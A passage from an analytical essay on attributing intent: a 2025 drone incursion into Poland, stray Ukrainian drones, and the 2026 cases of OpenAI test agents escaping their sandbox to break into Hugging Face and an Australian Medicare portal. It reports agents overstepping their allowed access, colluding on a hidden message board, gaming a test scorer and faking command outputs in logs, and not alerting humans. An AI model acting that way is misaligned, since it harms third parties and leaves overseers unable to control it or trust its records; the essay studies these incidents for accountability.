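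Jamming and spoofing may leave no mark on the airframe. Any evidence on board would be in the drone's memory, if it has one and it survives the crash. A jammed receiver may record a sudden loss of all satellites. A spoofed one may record a jump in signal strength, a shift in its clock, or a position inconsistent with the drone's motion sensor data. Radar can also show whether the drone flew from point to point or wandered, and nearby ships and aircraft may have reported satellite navigation faults at the same hour.

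Poland has published little of this kind of evidence. Bejda (2026), a secretary of state at the defence ministry, told parliament that the detailed analysis was secret and that its defence committee had heard it in a closed session two weeks after the incursion. Secrecy protects Polish radar, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the drones' tracks the way they could check Flight 655's altitudes in the published inquiry.

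### Testing the accounts against the evidence

Russia's range argument is the easiest to test. The western corner of the Bryansk region is only about 500 km from Poland, so a drone with a range of 700 km could have crossed the border. The 700 km limit is also doubtful, because the drone that fell in Mniszków, nearly 800 km from that corner, must have flown at least that far.

Empty fuel tanks are ambiguous evidence, because a drone runs out of fuel whether it is lost or on a planned one-way flight. An enlarged tank would be better evidence of planning, since someone would have to fit it before launch, but the findings Rzeczpospolita reported do not include one.

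Many analysts concluded from the number of drones that the incursion was deliberate, including Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute and Justin Crump of the risk consultancy Sibylline, who told the BBC that the scale made this almost certain. But one fault or jammer can affect many similar drones at once, as with vessels running identical software. The drones entered over seven hours, which rules out a single brief burst of jamming but is consistent with either waves of deliberate launches or jamming that lasted all night.

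A more telling clue may be that all the drones the inquiry identified were Gerberas, which are cheap decoys. If, hypothetically, one in five of the drones Russia launched that night was of another type, and interference diverted 30 drones at random, the chance that all 30 would be Gerberas is about one in 800. The diverted drones need not have been a random sample. Decoys may be easier to jam, or Russia may have sent them along routes closer to Poland. Still, anyone who blames jamming alone has to explain why all the identified drones were decoys.

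Distance is also evidence against an accident. A jammed drone could overshoot a target in part of western Ukraine and cross into Poland. But Oleśno is about 400 km from Ukraine, and a drone would reach it by accident only if the spoofing were sustained or its receiver never recovered. Belarus's explanation is most plausible for the several drones that crossed its territory, and does little to explain the rest.

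Some of the drones contained Polish SIM cards. Russian crews fit drones with mobile-phone modems so that they can steer them, receive pictures or check their position against phone masts. Euromaidan Press' *SIM cards in downed drones expose Russia’s months-long plan to target Poland* (2025) interpreted earlier discoveries of Polish and Lithuanian cards in drones as a sign of months of preparation. But searchers found those earlier drones in Ukraine's Kyiv and Kirovohrad regions, far from Poland. Ukraine had blocked roaming by the Russian cards that Shaheds often carry, and the Polish cards might have been a way around the block. Phone company records could show whether the drones that entered Poland connected to Polish masts that night, but prosecutors have kept the origin of their cards secret.

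People who think the incursion was deliberate and people who think it was an accident have both cited the absence of warheads. In their first statement, the prosecutors reported no trace of explosives on any drone they had examined. UNITED24 Media's *Absolutely Real Threat* reported that in November 2025 Lieutenant General Maciej Klisz, Poland's operational commander, said some had carried explosives. According to Rzeczpospolita's account of the closed inquiry, most were unarmed and the public will not learn what the drones that pilots shot down were carrying. Unarmed drones would be consistent with a government probing Poland's defences without wanting to kill anyone, but also with an accident, because decoys often fly without a warhead.

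Rzeczpospolita's sources say that investigators lean towards the view that the incursion was a deliberate test of Polish procedures, which would also have made NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. The public evidence also points to a deliberate test, but not strongly enough to justify the certainty Poland's representative expressed two days after the event. It is also consistent with Russian commanders having accepted the risk that drones sent towards Ukraine would enter Poland. Russian missiles had entered Poland in December 2023 and March 2024, according to Liberal.gr's *Πολωνία*, so commanders who then sent dozens of long-range decoys towards western Ukraine could foresee that some would cross the border.

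### Acting without agreeing on intent

Belarus's warning was useful whatever had caused the incursion. Polish officials said so publicly, even though relations were so bad that Poland was about to close the border. The warning is also modest evidence that Belarus was not taking part in a secret test of Polish air defences, since it would then have had little reason to alert Poland. It is weaker evidence about Russia, which might have planned such a test without telling its ally.

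Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty. A member can do this whenever it considers its territory, political independence or security under threat, without having to prove that anyone meant to threaten it. On 12 September NATO announced Operation Eastern Sentry. Denmark contributed two F-16s and a frigate, France three Rafale jets and Germany four Eurofighters. The Netherlands sent Poland air-defence systems and 300 soldiers, and the Czech Republic sent three helicopters.

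All of these measures made sense under every explanation, because Poland needed better defences against stray drones as much as against hostile ones. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, spoke of Russia's "recklessness", a word allies could accept whether they thought the incursion was planned or careless. If the allies had proposed striking the launch sites, they would first have had to settle the disagreement with Washington.

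A response that does not depend on intent also does little to punish a deliberate incursion. If Russia was testing Poland, it learned which aircraft NATO would send and how many drones would get through, while the main consequences for Russia were the loss of cheap decoys and a stronger NATO presence. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) read the incursion as a sign that Russia would raise tension to make the West accept its terms for ending the war. A government that shares this reading could reasonably find the allied response too mild.

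Other governments have reacted to a single drone in very different ways. *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*, a 2018 study by Woodhams and Borrie for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes an unarmed Indian drone that crossed the disputed frontier with China in December 2017. India said it had lost control of the aircraft because of a technical failure. China complained of an invasion of its airspace, but the two governments resolved the matter diplomatically. Two months later Israel shot down an Iranian drone in its airspace and bombed Iranian positions in Syria, losing a fighter jet. Israel was already treating Iran's presence in Syria as hostile, so it had less reason to wait for an explanation.

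### Stray Ukrainian drones in 2026

In March 2026 Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea, and some of its drones ended up in neighbouring countries. Two fell near Kouvola in south-eastern Finland on 29 March, the same day Ukraine attacked the port of Ust-Luga. The Finnish Air Force identified one as a Ukrainian AN-196, a long-range attack drone. The wreck north of Kouvola still had a live warhead, which the Finns destroyed in a controlled explosion.

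Ukraine apologised, said it had not directed any drones at Finland, and said Russian interference was probably to blame. Finland's prime minister also thought jamming was a likely cause. No published receiver log proves jamming, but the explanation fits the type of drone and the attack on Ust-Luga that day, and Ukraine had no plausible reason to bomb Finland. A drone's warhead shows how much harm it could have done, but is poor evidence of where its owner wanted it to go. Finland treated the arrival of an armed drone as an accident, while Poland called the incursion there deliberate even though most of the drones it found were unarmed.

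A case in Latvia was harder to attribute. On 7 May, two suspected Ukrainian drones entered from Russia, and one exploded at an oil storage site in Rēzekne. Officials thought the drones were probably strays but did not rule out that Russia had launched captured Ukrainian drones as a provocation. Poland's defence minister has since given a similar warning, according to Fakti.bg's *Poland drops case of drones with Polish SIM cards*. If he is right to worry, identifying a wreck's manufacturer no longer establishes even who launched the drone, and investigators need to trace its flight path back to the launch site.

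An accident can also give a hostile government a pretext. Russian officials suggested that the Baltic states had let Ukraine use their airspace, and the Kremlin's spokesman said that Russia would respond to any country that did. The Baltic governments denied it and mostly blamed Russia for the stray drones, since it had started the war and was doing the jamming. If jamming diverted the drones that reached Poland, the jammers were probably Ukrainian, yet few people in Warsaw would have blamed Kyiv. Not blaming a country for defending itself seems fair, but it shows that governments assign responsibility for an incident partly according to who they think is responsible for the war.

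### When a drone chooses its own route

The drones in these cases were autonomous only in a limited sense, because they mostly flew preset routes. Someone loaded a list of points before launch, and the autopilot followed it, perhaps with corrections from an operator through the phone modem. This helps investigators, because the list is close to a written order. If the Polish authorities recovered a Gerbera's memory and found a point near Warsaw in it, jamming would be a very poor explanation for that drone's flight.

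A drone that plans its own route may contain no list of preset waypoints. Suppose its owner instructs it to reach a depot in western Ukraine while avoiding air defences, and its software calculates that the safest path passes through Poland. The wreck would contain a destination in Ukraine and a record of the flight across Polish territory. Nobody would have ordered the crossing, and neither jamming nor a malfunction would have caused it, so the owner could truthfully say that the drone's software selected the route.

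Investigators would then have to check what border restrictions the owner had set for the drone. If Poland was marked as forbidden and the drone entered anyway, error or interference becomes more likely. If Poland was not marked, the owner either forgot or did not care, and test records might show whether earlier versions had taken the same shortcut. Investigators would also need the exact software and that night's sensor readings to replay the decision, and even an accurate replay would show only why the drone turned west.

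When a drone chooses its own targets, its orders determine even less of what it does. A drone instructed to attack "air-defence radars" could strike a Polish radar just across the border, and the wreckage would look the same whether its owner had hoped for that or had never thought of it. Most of the useful evidence would be in the owner's instructions, maps and test results, which a hostile government is unlikely to hand over.

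## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outside researchers read the records of about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning, whereas the Polish investigators had the wreckage of the drones but none of the owner's records.

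Both companies are headquartered in the United States, so no government had to decide whether to retaliate. But the break-in has the fullest public record of any intrusion by AI agents, so readers can closely compare what the victim knew with what the system's owner knew.

### From the first warnings to the August reports

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can break into software through a specific security flaw. An agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous cyber work, to measure what the models could do without them.

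The agents shared one service, an internal store from which they could install software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in the store and used it to reach the internet. The agents took over an unprotected test environment that a customer of another cloud company had set up, and used it as a relay. They also found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online. They uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal more credentials and later run the agents' commands.

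| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the companies knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training leave notes for one another in the package store, and some reach the internet | An OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 26 June–5 July | Agents take administrator control of the store and overload it | OpenAI finds the takeover, repairs the store and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Agents start a new message board, reach the internet again and find Hugging Face credentials | Neither company reports having noticed |
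| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intruder and shuts it out, without knowing whose it is |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI asks the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own systems and set off an alert | OpenAI realises that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

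OpenAI learned almost by chance that it was responsible. While investigating the alert of 19 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, and learned that the company had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail of the affair. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July, gave a talk about it at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and published its technical report on 26 August, the same day the outside researchers published theirs.

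For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI did not know that the attacking system was its own. If a foreign government had asked on 17 July whether OpenAI was responsible, the company would probably have said no and believed it. Three days later it would have had to retract that answer, as the United States did with Admiral Crowe's first account of Flight 655.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that a victim can learn a lot about an attack on its own. By 16 July, the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents ran the attack from start to finish. It also thought the system was built on tools for security research, which was close to the truth.

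Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. It thought the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. In both cases, the attacker would have wanted to get in, and the company's disclosure doesn't mention that a laboratory might have lost control of a test. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

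Hugging Face's analysts first gave the attack data to commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The analysts then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the technical account that Hugging Face published later, after it had begun working with OpenAI. The account covers about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs on a sandbox the agents had used, matched them with its own records, and decrypted most of the material the agents had encrypted.

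Two clues pointed to OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the network name of OpenAI's package store. Some agents had also contacted Hugging Face directly from an OpenAI server, and Hugging Face had rejected them as bots. Neither clue showed that OpenAI's own agents were at work there, since an intruder can plant a name or route an attack through somebody else's machine, as George did with Karen's computer in Lin's example. The matching credentials were much better evidence, because two companies had found them independently.

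The agent's motive was harder to see from outside. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, with some caution. That is a fair description of the conduct, but a spy exploring a system for the first time might behave the same way.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, more than a day before Hugging Face shut out the rest. An intelligence analyst watching the traffic could reasonably have concluded that somebody had ordered a withdrawal. The outside researchers think some process killed the agents unexpectedly, but they do not know which process or why.

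### What only OpenAI could see

The outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents communicated by creating folders in the package store and using the folder names as messages.

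About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, though OpenAI ran it here without the usual filters.

The researchers also had evidence on all three explanations from the vessel example, and it favors error over an intended act or a compromise. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, which is evidence against an intended act. To measure gaps in their records, the researchers took 100 messages from the board at random and searched for the senders. They traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and another six to a likely sender among OpenAI's agents. This result also makes a compromise unlikely, since an outsider steering the agents through the board would have left many more messages that the researchers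 couldn't trace.

Many agents were following orders of a sort. One agent, which had taken over the notes of the board's founder, divided work among the others and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Researchers picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that led back to this coordinator. An investigator who found such an assignment might look for the person who gave it, but no such person existed. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes this training carried over to the improvised board.

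### What the agents were after

Words such as "wanted" and "believed" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote in their reasoning before they acted. Many of the agents were stuck. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Some tasks are impossible because the specified flaw cannot be used to break in.

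Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected a scoring program to check their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore set up projects to find out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues in data from other runs of the test.

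The agents broke into Hugging Face to get around that check, but OpenAI had never installed it. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated. Anyone working only from Hugging Face's server logs would be very unlikely to discover this.

Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They had an AI model label the motives in each agent's reasoning, allowing more than one per agent. It labeled 97 with an interest in the scorer, 89 with looking for solutions or other agents' records, 66 with a general interest in credentials and shared infrastructure, and 21 with helping other agents. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they warn that the two leading motives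 often overlapped.

In its first admission, OpenAI (2026) instead emphasized the search for an answer, describing the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test, and its August report still says they were looking for solutions online. On either account, the agents were cheating on a test. The researchers' version better explains how widely the agents searched, because an agent trying to understand a scoring program it can't see has a reason to open almost anything, whereas one looking only for an answer can stop when it finds one.

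The records also show that the agents' scruples did little to restrain them. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from the hijacked relay because it considered that social engineering. A third carried on after writing "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." In three to six cases an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

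### Faked entries in the logs

In the vessel example, the owner might forge the logs, but at OpenAI the agents themselves tried to falsify the record because they thought the scorer would read it.

The agents learned to fake the results of their own commands. In one case, an agent ran a command that should have printed REAL, but the record contains SPOOFTEST instead. The researchers found faked results in at least 96 records, about 7% of those they had. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the scorer and hardly ever about fooling people. The researchers looked for subtler fakes and found none, but they could not rule them out because a good fake would be hard to spot.

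OpenAI's report seems to contradict this, stating that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues state that the records OpenAI gave them contain results that agents had altered. Both may be right if the log accurately stored the text returned to the agent, but that text misrepresented what the machine had done. If that is what OpenAI means, its statement is accurate but far too reassuring for an investigator who wants to know what the machine did.

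Crashes and restarts also erased parts of many records. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, so the agents could in principle have edited or deleted messages beforehand. The researchers consider this unlikely, because they saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed.

More time and fuller access to the records changed what the researchers found. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. The researchers discovered the faked results on the third visit, after OpenAI had given them a nearly complete set. If they had published after the planned two days, they would not have known that any of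 the records contained false entries.

### Chain of thought as evidence of motive

The agents' written reasoning is the best evidence of why they acted, and there are good reasons to take it seriously. They wrote it before each action, whereas the Vincennes crew testified afterwards. It also incriminates them, since agents wrote openly that they were cheating and exceeding what the user had authorised. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but a search for agents disguising their reasoning to fool the scorer found none. One agent supposed that its thoughts were not necessarily logged. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, which may be part of the reason the agents had not learned to be careful about what they wrote there.

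That candour depends on how a model was trained and on what it expects others to read. A later model that had learned to expect investigators to read its reasoning might write something more presentable. Even a candid chain of thought may leave out some of the causes of the action. The scarcity of written plans to deceive humans is reassuring, but it is therefore weaker evidence than an open admission would be.

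Nobody could read all the records, either. Many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise them. The researchers found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking label, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if it had. They checked what they could by hand, but could not have done the work in the time available without the model's help. A foreign government could still fairly object that a model involved in the attack had sorted the evidence.

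### OpenAI's interest in the verdict

OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions for the outside investigation. It could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased the rest. It also commented on drafts, which led to changes in emphasis and tone. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The researchers admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where they noted it.

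A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has by law when it investigates American air crashes. METR has a longer list of requirements. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months.

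The most serious gap concerns tolerated risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the package store as a message board and a way into the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July others discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew of and let the tests resume two days later.

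OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the message board's significance at the time. If so, this was mostly an error. A less generous reader would say that OpenAI had accepted that its agents would attack its own systems and had not thought about anyone else's. The public evidence fits that description quite well. The outside researchers could not settle the matter because the agreed scope of their work excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the question that would matter most to an angry victim.

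OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events, and stresses that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the dangerous actions. But it also disclosed that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs used to produce the research model. These disclosures deserve more weight than the reassurances because they make the company look worse.

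### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called the affair a "rogue AI incident", as did much of the other coverage. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, disputes the word "rogue", arguing that the agents were pursuing an assigned task. The word affects who gets the blame, because it suggests that the agents' owner stopped being responsible for them once they escaped their sandbox. If they were pursuing their task badly, responsibility traces back to the people who wrote the task, trained the model and chose the safeguards.

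There are good reasons to accept Khlaaf's view. Every agent in the attack seems to have started with an ExploitGym task, and the agents went looking for the scorer because they were trying to pass. Nothing in the reports suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI had told them to break into software, switched off the filters, given some of them enough computing budget to run for days, and set many of them unsolvable tasks.

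The instructions ruled out the methods the agents used, and the agents knew it. Their chains of thought contradict Fortune's earlier suggestion that the AI did not know it was hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Those tasks also don't fully explain the agents' behavior. Some agents agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. One coordinator asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath", and the volunteer went ahead.

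"Unauthorised" is a better word than "rogue". It means that nobody at OpenAI approved the break-in, but leaves open how much the company should have foreseen. It would also be more useful in diplomacy, because a government that hears "rogue" may suspect the system's owner of preparing an excuse.

### What a rival government would have received and believed

The servers could plausibly have belonged to a ministry in a country on bad terms with the United States, since an OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government portal. The ministry would then have had its own logs from the first day. It might not have had the relay's logs, because those were on a sandbox hosted by an American cloud company that had no particular reason to help it. It would have received OpenAI's admission about a week after the attack ended, and redacted reports more than a month later. It would almost certainly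 not have received the raw records, which contain working attack methods and details of how OpenAI trains and runs its models.

The ministry would have believed its own logs and the matching credentials. It would probably have accepted that the agents were OpenAI's, because a company has little reason to confess falsely to an attack. It could much more easily have doubted that the agents acted without orders. The evidence for this is the text of their instructions and chains of thought, and an AI company could fabricate many convincing transcripts more easily than almost anyone.

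The ministry could have tested the transcripts by choosing some moments from its own logs and asking for the records of the agents active at those times, without explaining its choices. Forging records to match thousands of actions that another government had already logged would be very difficult. A good match would show that the transcripts describe real events, though it would not prove that the reasoning in them was genuine. The test would have needed better records than OpenAI had at hand, because the transcripts gave no times for individual actions and the researchers had to estimate them.

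Some of OpenAI's conduct was a costly signal. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model, and it locked away the model's files. It also disclosed that the agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems, which would be a strange side effect of a planned operation. But a rival could not easily tell how much OpenAI lost by giving up an unreleased model.

The ministry would also have known what the agents took. At Hugging Face this included private files from CyberGym, a test closely related to ExploitGym, and few spies would have wanted those files. But the agents also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, its source code and its internal messaging system, which a spy would want. OpenAI's innocent explanation for taking the credentials depends on the agents' reasoning, which the ministry could not check.

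## The OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the government agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the break-in on 24 September 2026, while attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

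Albanese was angry that OpenAI had taken so long to tell him about the break-in, but he treated it as something nobody had ordered. He relied mostly on the company's word, which a less friendly government might well have refused to accept.

### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model research questions on many subjects. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reported that one was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to answer from published statistics.

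The model had trouble finding them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, partly from emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. This happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

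OpenAI had not asked this agent to hack anything, unlike the agents in the Hugging Face attack. It was given an ordinary research question, and the sites it tried hold the kind of statistics that might answer it. That is good evidence that the break-in was an error. It is also uncomfortable for OpenAI, because it means that such a task can end in a break-in.

There is less evidence on tolerated risk. Nobody has shown publicly whether the people running the research tasks in June knew that other agents had reached the internet in May, or whether they had considered what a persistent model might do when a website blocked it.

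### What the first accounts left out

On 28 September OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology with an account of what its models had done at four Australian organisations. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays it at length. The account went further than what the company and Australian ministers had said earlier that month. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had described the contact with the three organisations other than Services Australia as "entirely normal".

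| Organisation | First account | OpenAI's account of 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | OpenAI's email of 10 September: the model read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI had no evidence that it accessed credentials | The model ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Marles: normal use of public information | Agents downloaded material that appears to have been public. Separate attempts to get past access controls failed |
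| Victorian Department of Health | Marles: normal use of public information | Agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve a reporting system's configuration and aggregate survey statistics |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Marles: normal use of public information | A model used a public crime map to obtain application settings, operational jobs and logs |

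OpenAI found no sign that its models had opened anyone's medical or crime records, and Australian officials said the Medicare portal is separate from the systems that hold personal claims.

The change on credentials matters more than its place in a list suggests, because a password or access key is far more useful to a spy than a table of medicine spending. OpenAI first told Services Australia that there was no evidence the model had accessed any credentials. Its public account says the model did take some, but doesn't specify which ones or what they would open. The company most likely changed its account because it kept looking and found more. Australia took the correction calmly, but a government that already suspected OpenAI could have read it as an admission that the first message was false.

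### An email to a public inbox

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. It told no one in Australia until 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the break-in, when it emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. Canberra time about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

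Services Australia's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of that inbox. They began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, the agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email. By then some government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce it before the government was ready.

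Australia's own procedures account for those nine days, but OpenAI was responsible for the four weeks before them. The company told ITPro that it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, was later more candid, saying that his colleagues had seen the break-in as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). Security researchers usually report a flaw in someone else's website this way, which makes sense when they have only found the flaw, but OpenAI's model had also used it on a foreign government's server.

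HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the email. OpenAI's security team had by then known for about three weeks that the company's model had entered an Australian government server. There is no public evidence that Altman knew about the break-in at the time, so he may have met Marles without having been told.

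Australian agencies seem not to have noticed the break-in themselves, and Albanese asked investigators to find out why government systems had missed it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Kwon agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Services Australia learned of the break-in, the culprit and the explanation from a single message by the company responsible, whereas Hugging Face had caught its intruder on its own.

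### Canberra's response

Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern". Altman admitted that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Albanese also set up a taskforce, and Marles said the incident raised questions about whether somebody had broken the law. When OpenAI apologised five days later, Albanese welcomed the apology and described the company as very constructive and open, according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*.

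A parliamentary committee on AI questioned Kwon in Sydney on 6 October, after Altman declined to appear. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Kwon told the members that "our response here was not good enough" and that the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. He said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, with an alarm that sounded if one used the internet in a way it should not. His one piece of evidence that this worked was that OpenAI had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours the week before.

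The committee wrote to Albanese six days later. It asked the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, where they could report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also asked that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they gave Australian security agencies early access to them. Either measure would give the government some evidence of its own the next time a company reports an accident.

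On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own departments and agencies. It did not publish the review or its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Signals Directorate confirmed OpenAI's account from Australian server logs or accepted it without checking. *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (Bot Mutiny blog, 2026) sets out the main proposals. The government is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and ways to protect companies that report promptly. It is also to consider a new offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent.

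That offence would cover tolerated risk directly, because a prosecutor would not need to prove that anyone at the company wanted the harm. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke compared the present problem to a person claiming not to have known that "the computer was loaded". The government still blamed "a rogue AI agent" in its press release, though Khlaaf disputes the word "rogue".

OpenAI is unlikely to face charges. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but the lack of an investigation does not establish that. Albanese plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can impose large penalties. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, doubts that fines will work on companies this rich and wants their leaders to be criminally liable.

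Albanese complained to Altman, so the public dealings were between a government and a foreign company. International law has rules on when a state is responsible for a private firm's conduct, but Albanese did not publicly press the question of whether the United States was responsible for OpenAI's. The United States could also have pointed out that it was affected too. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer. This makes an American operation against Australia an even less likely explanation, since such an operation would have had no need to probe those sites.

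### Why the explanation was easy to accept

OpenAI reported the break-in, which Australia had not noticed. A company that had meant to take the files would have had good reason to keep quiet, so the report was evidence that the break-in was an error.

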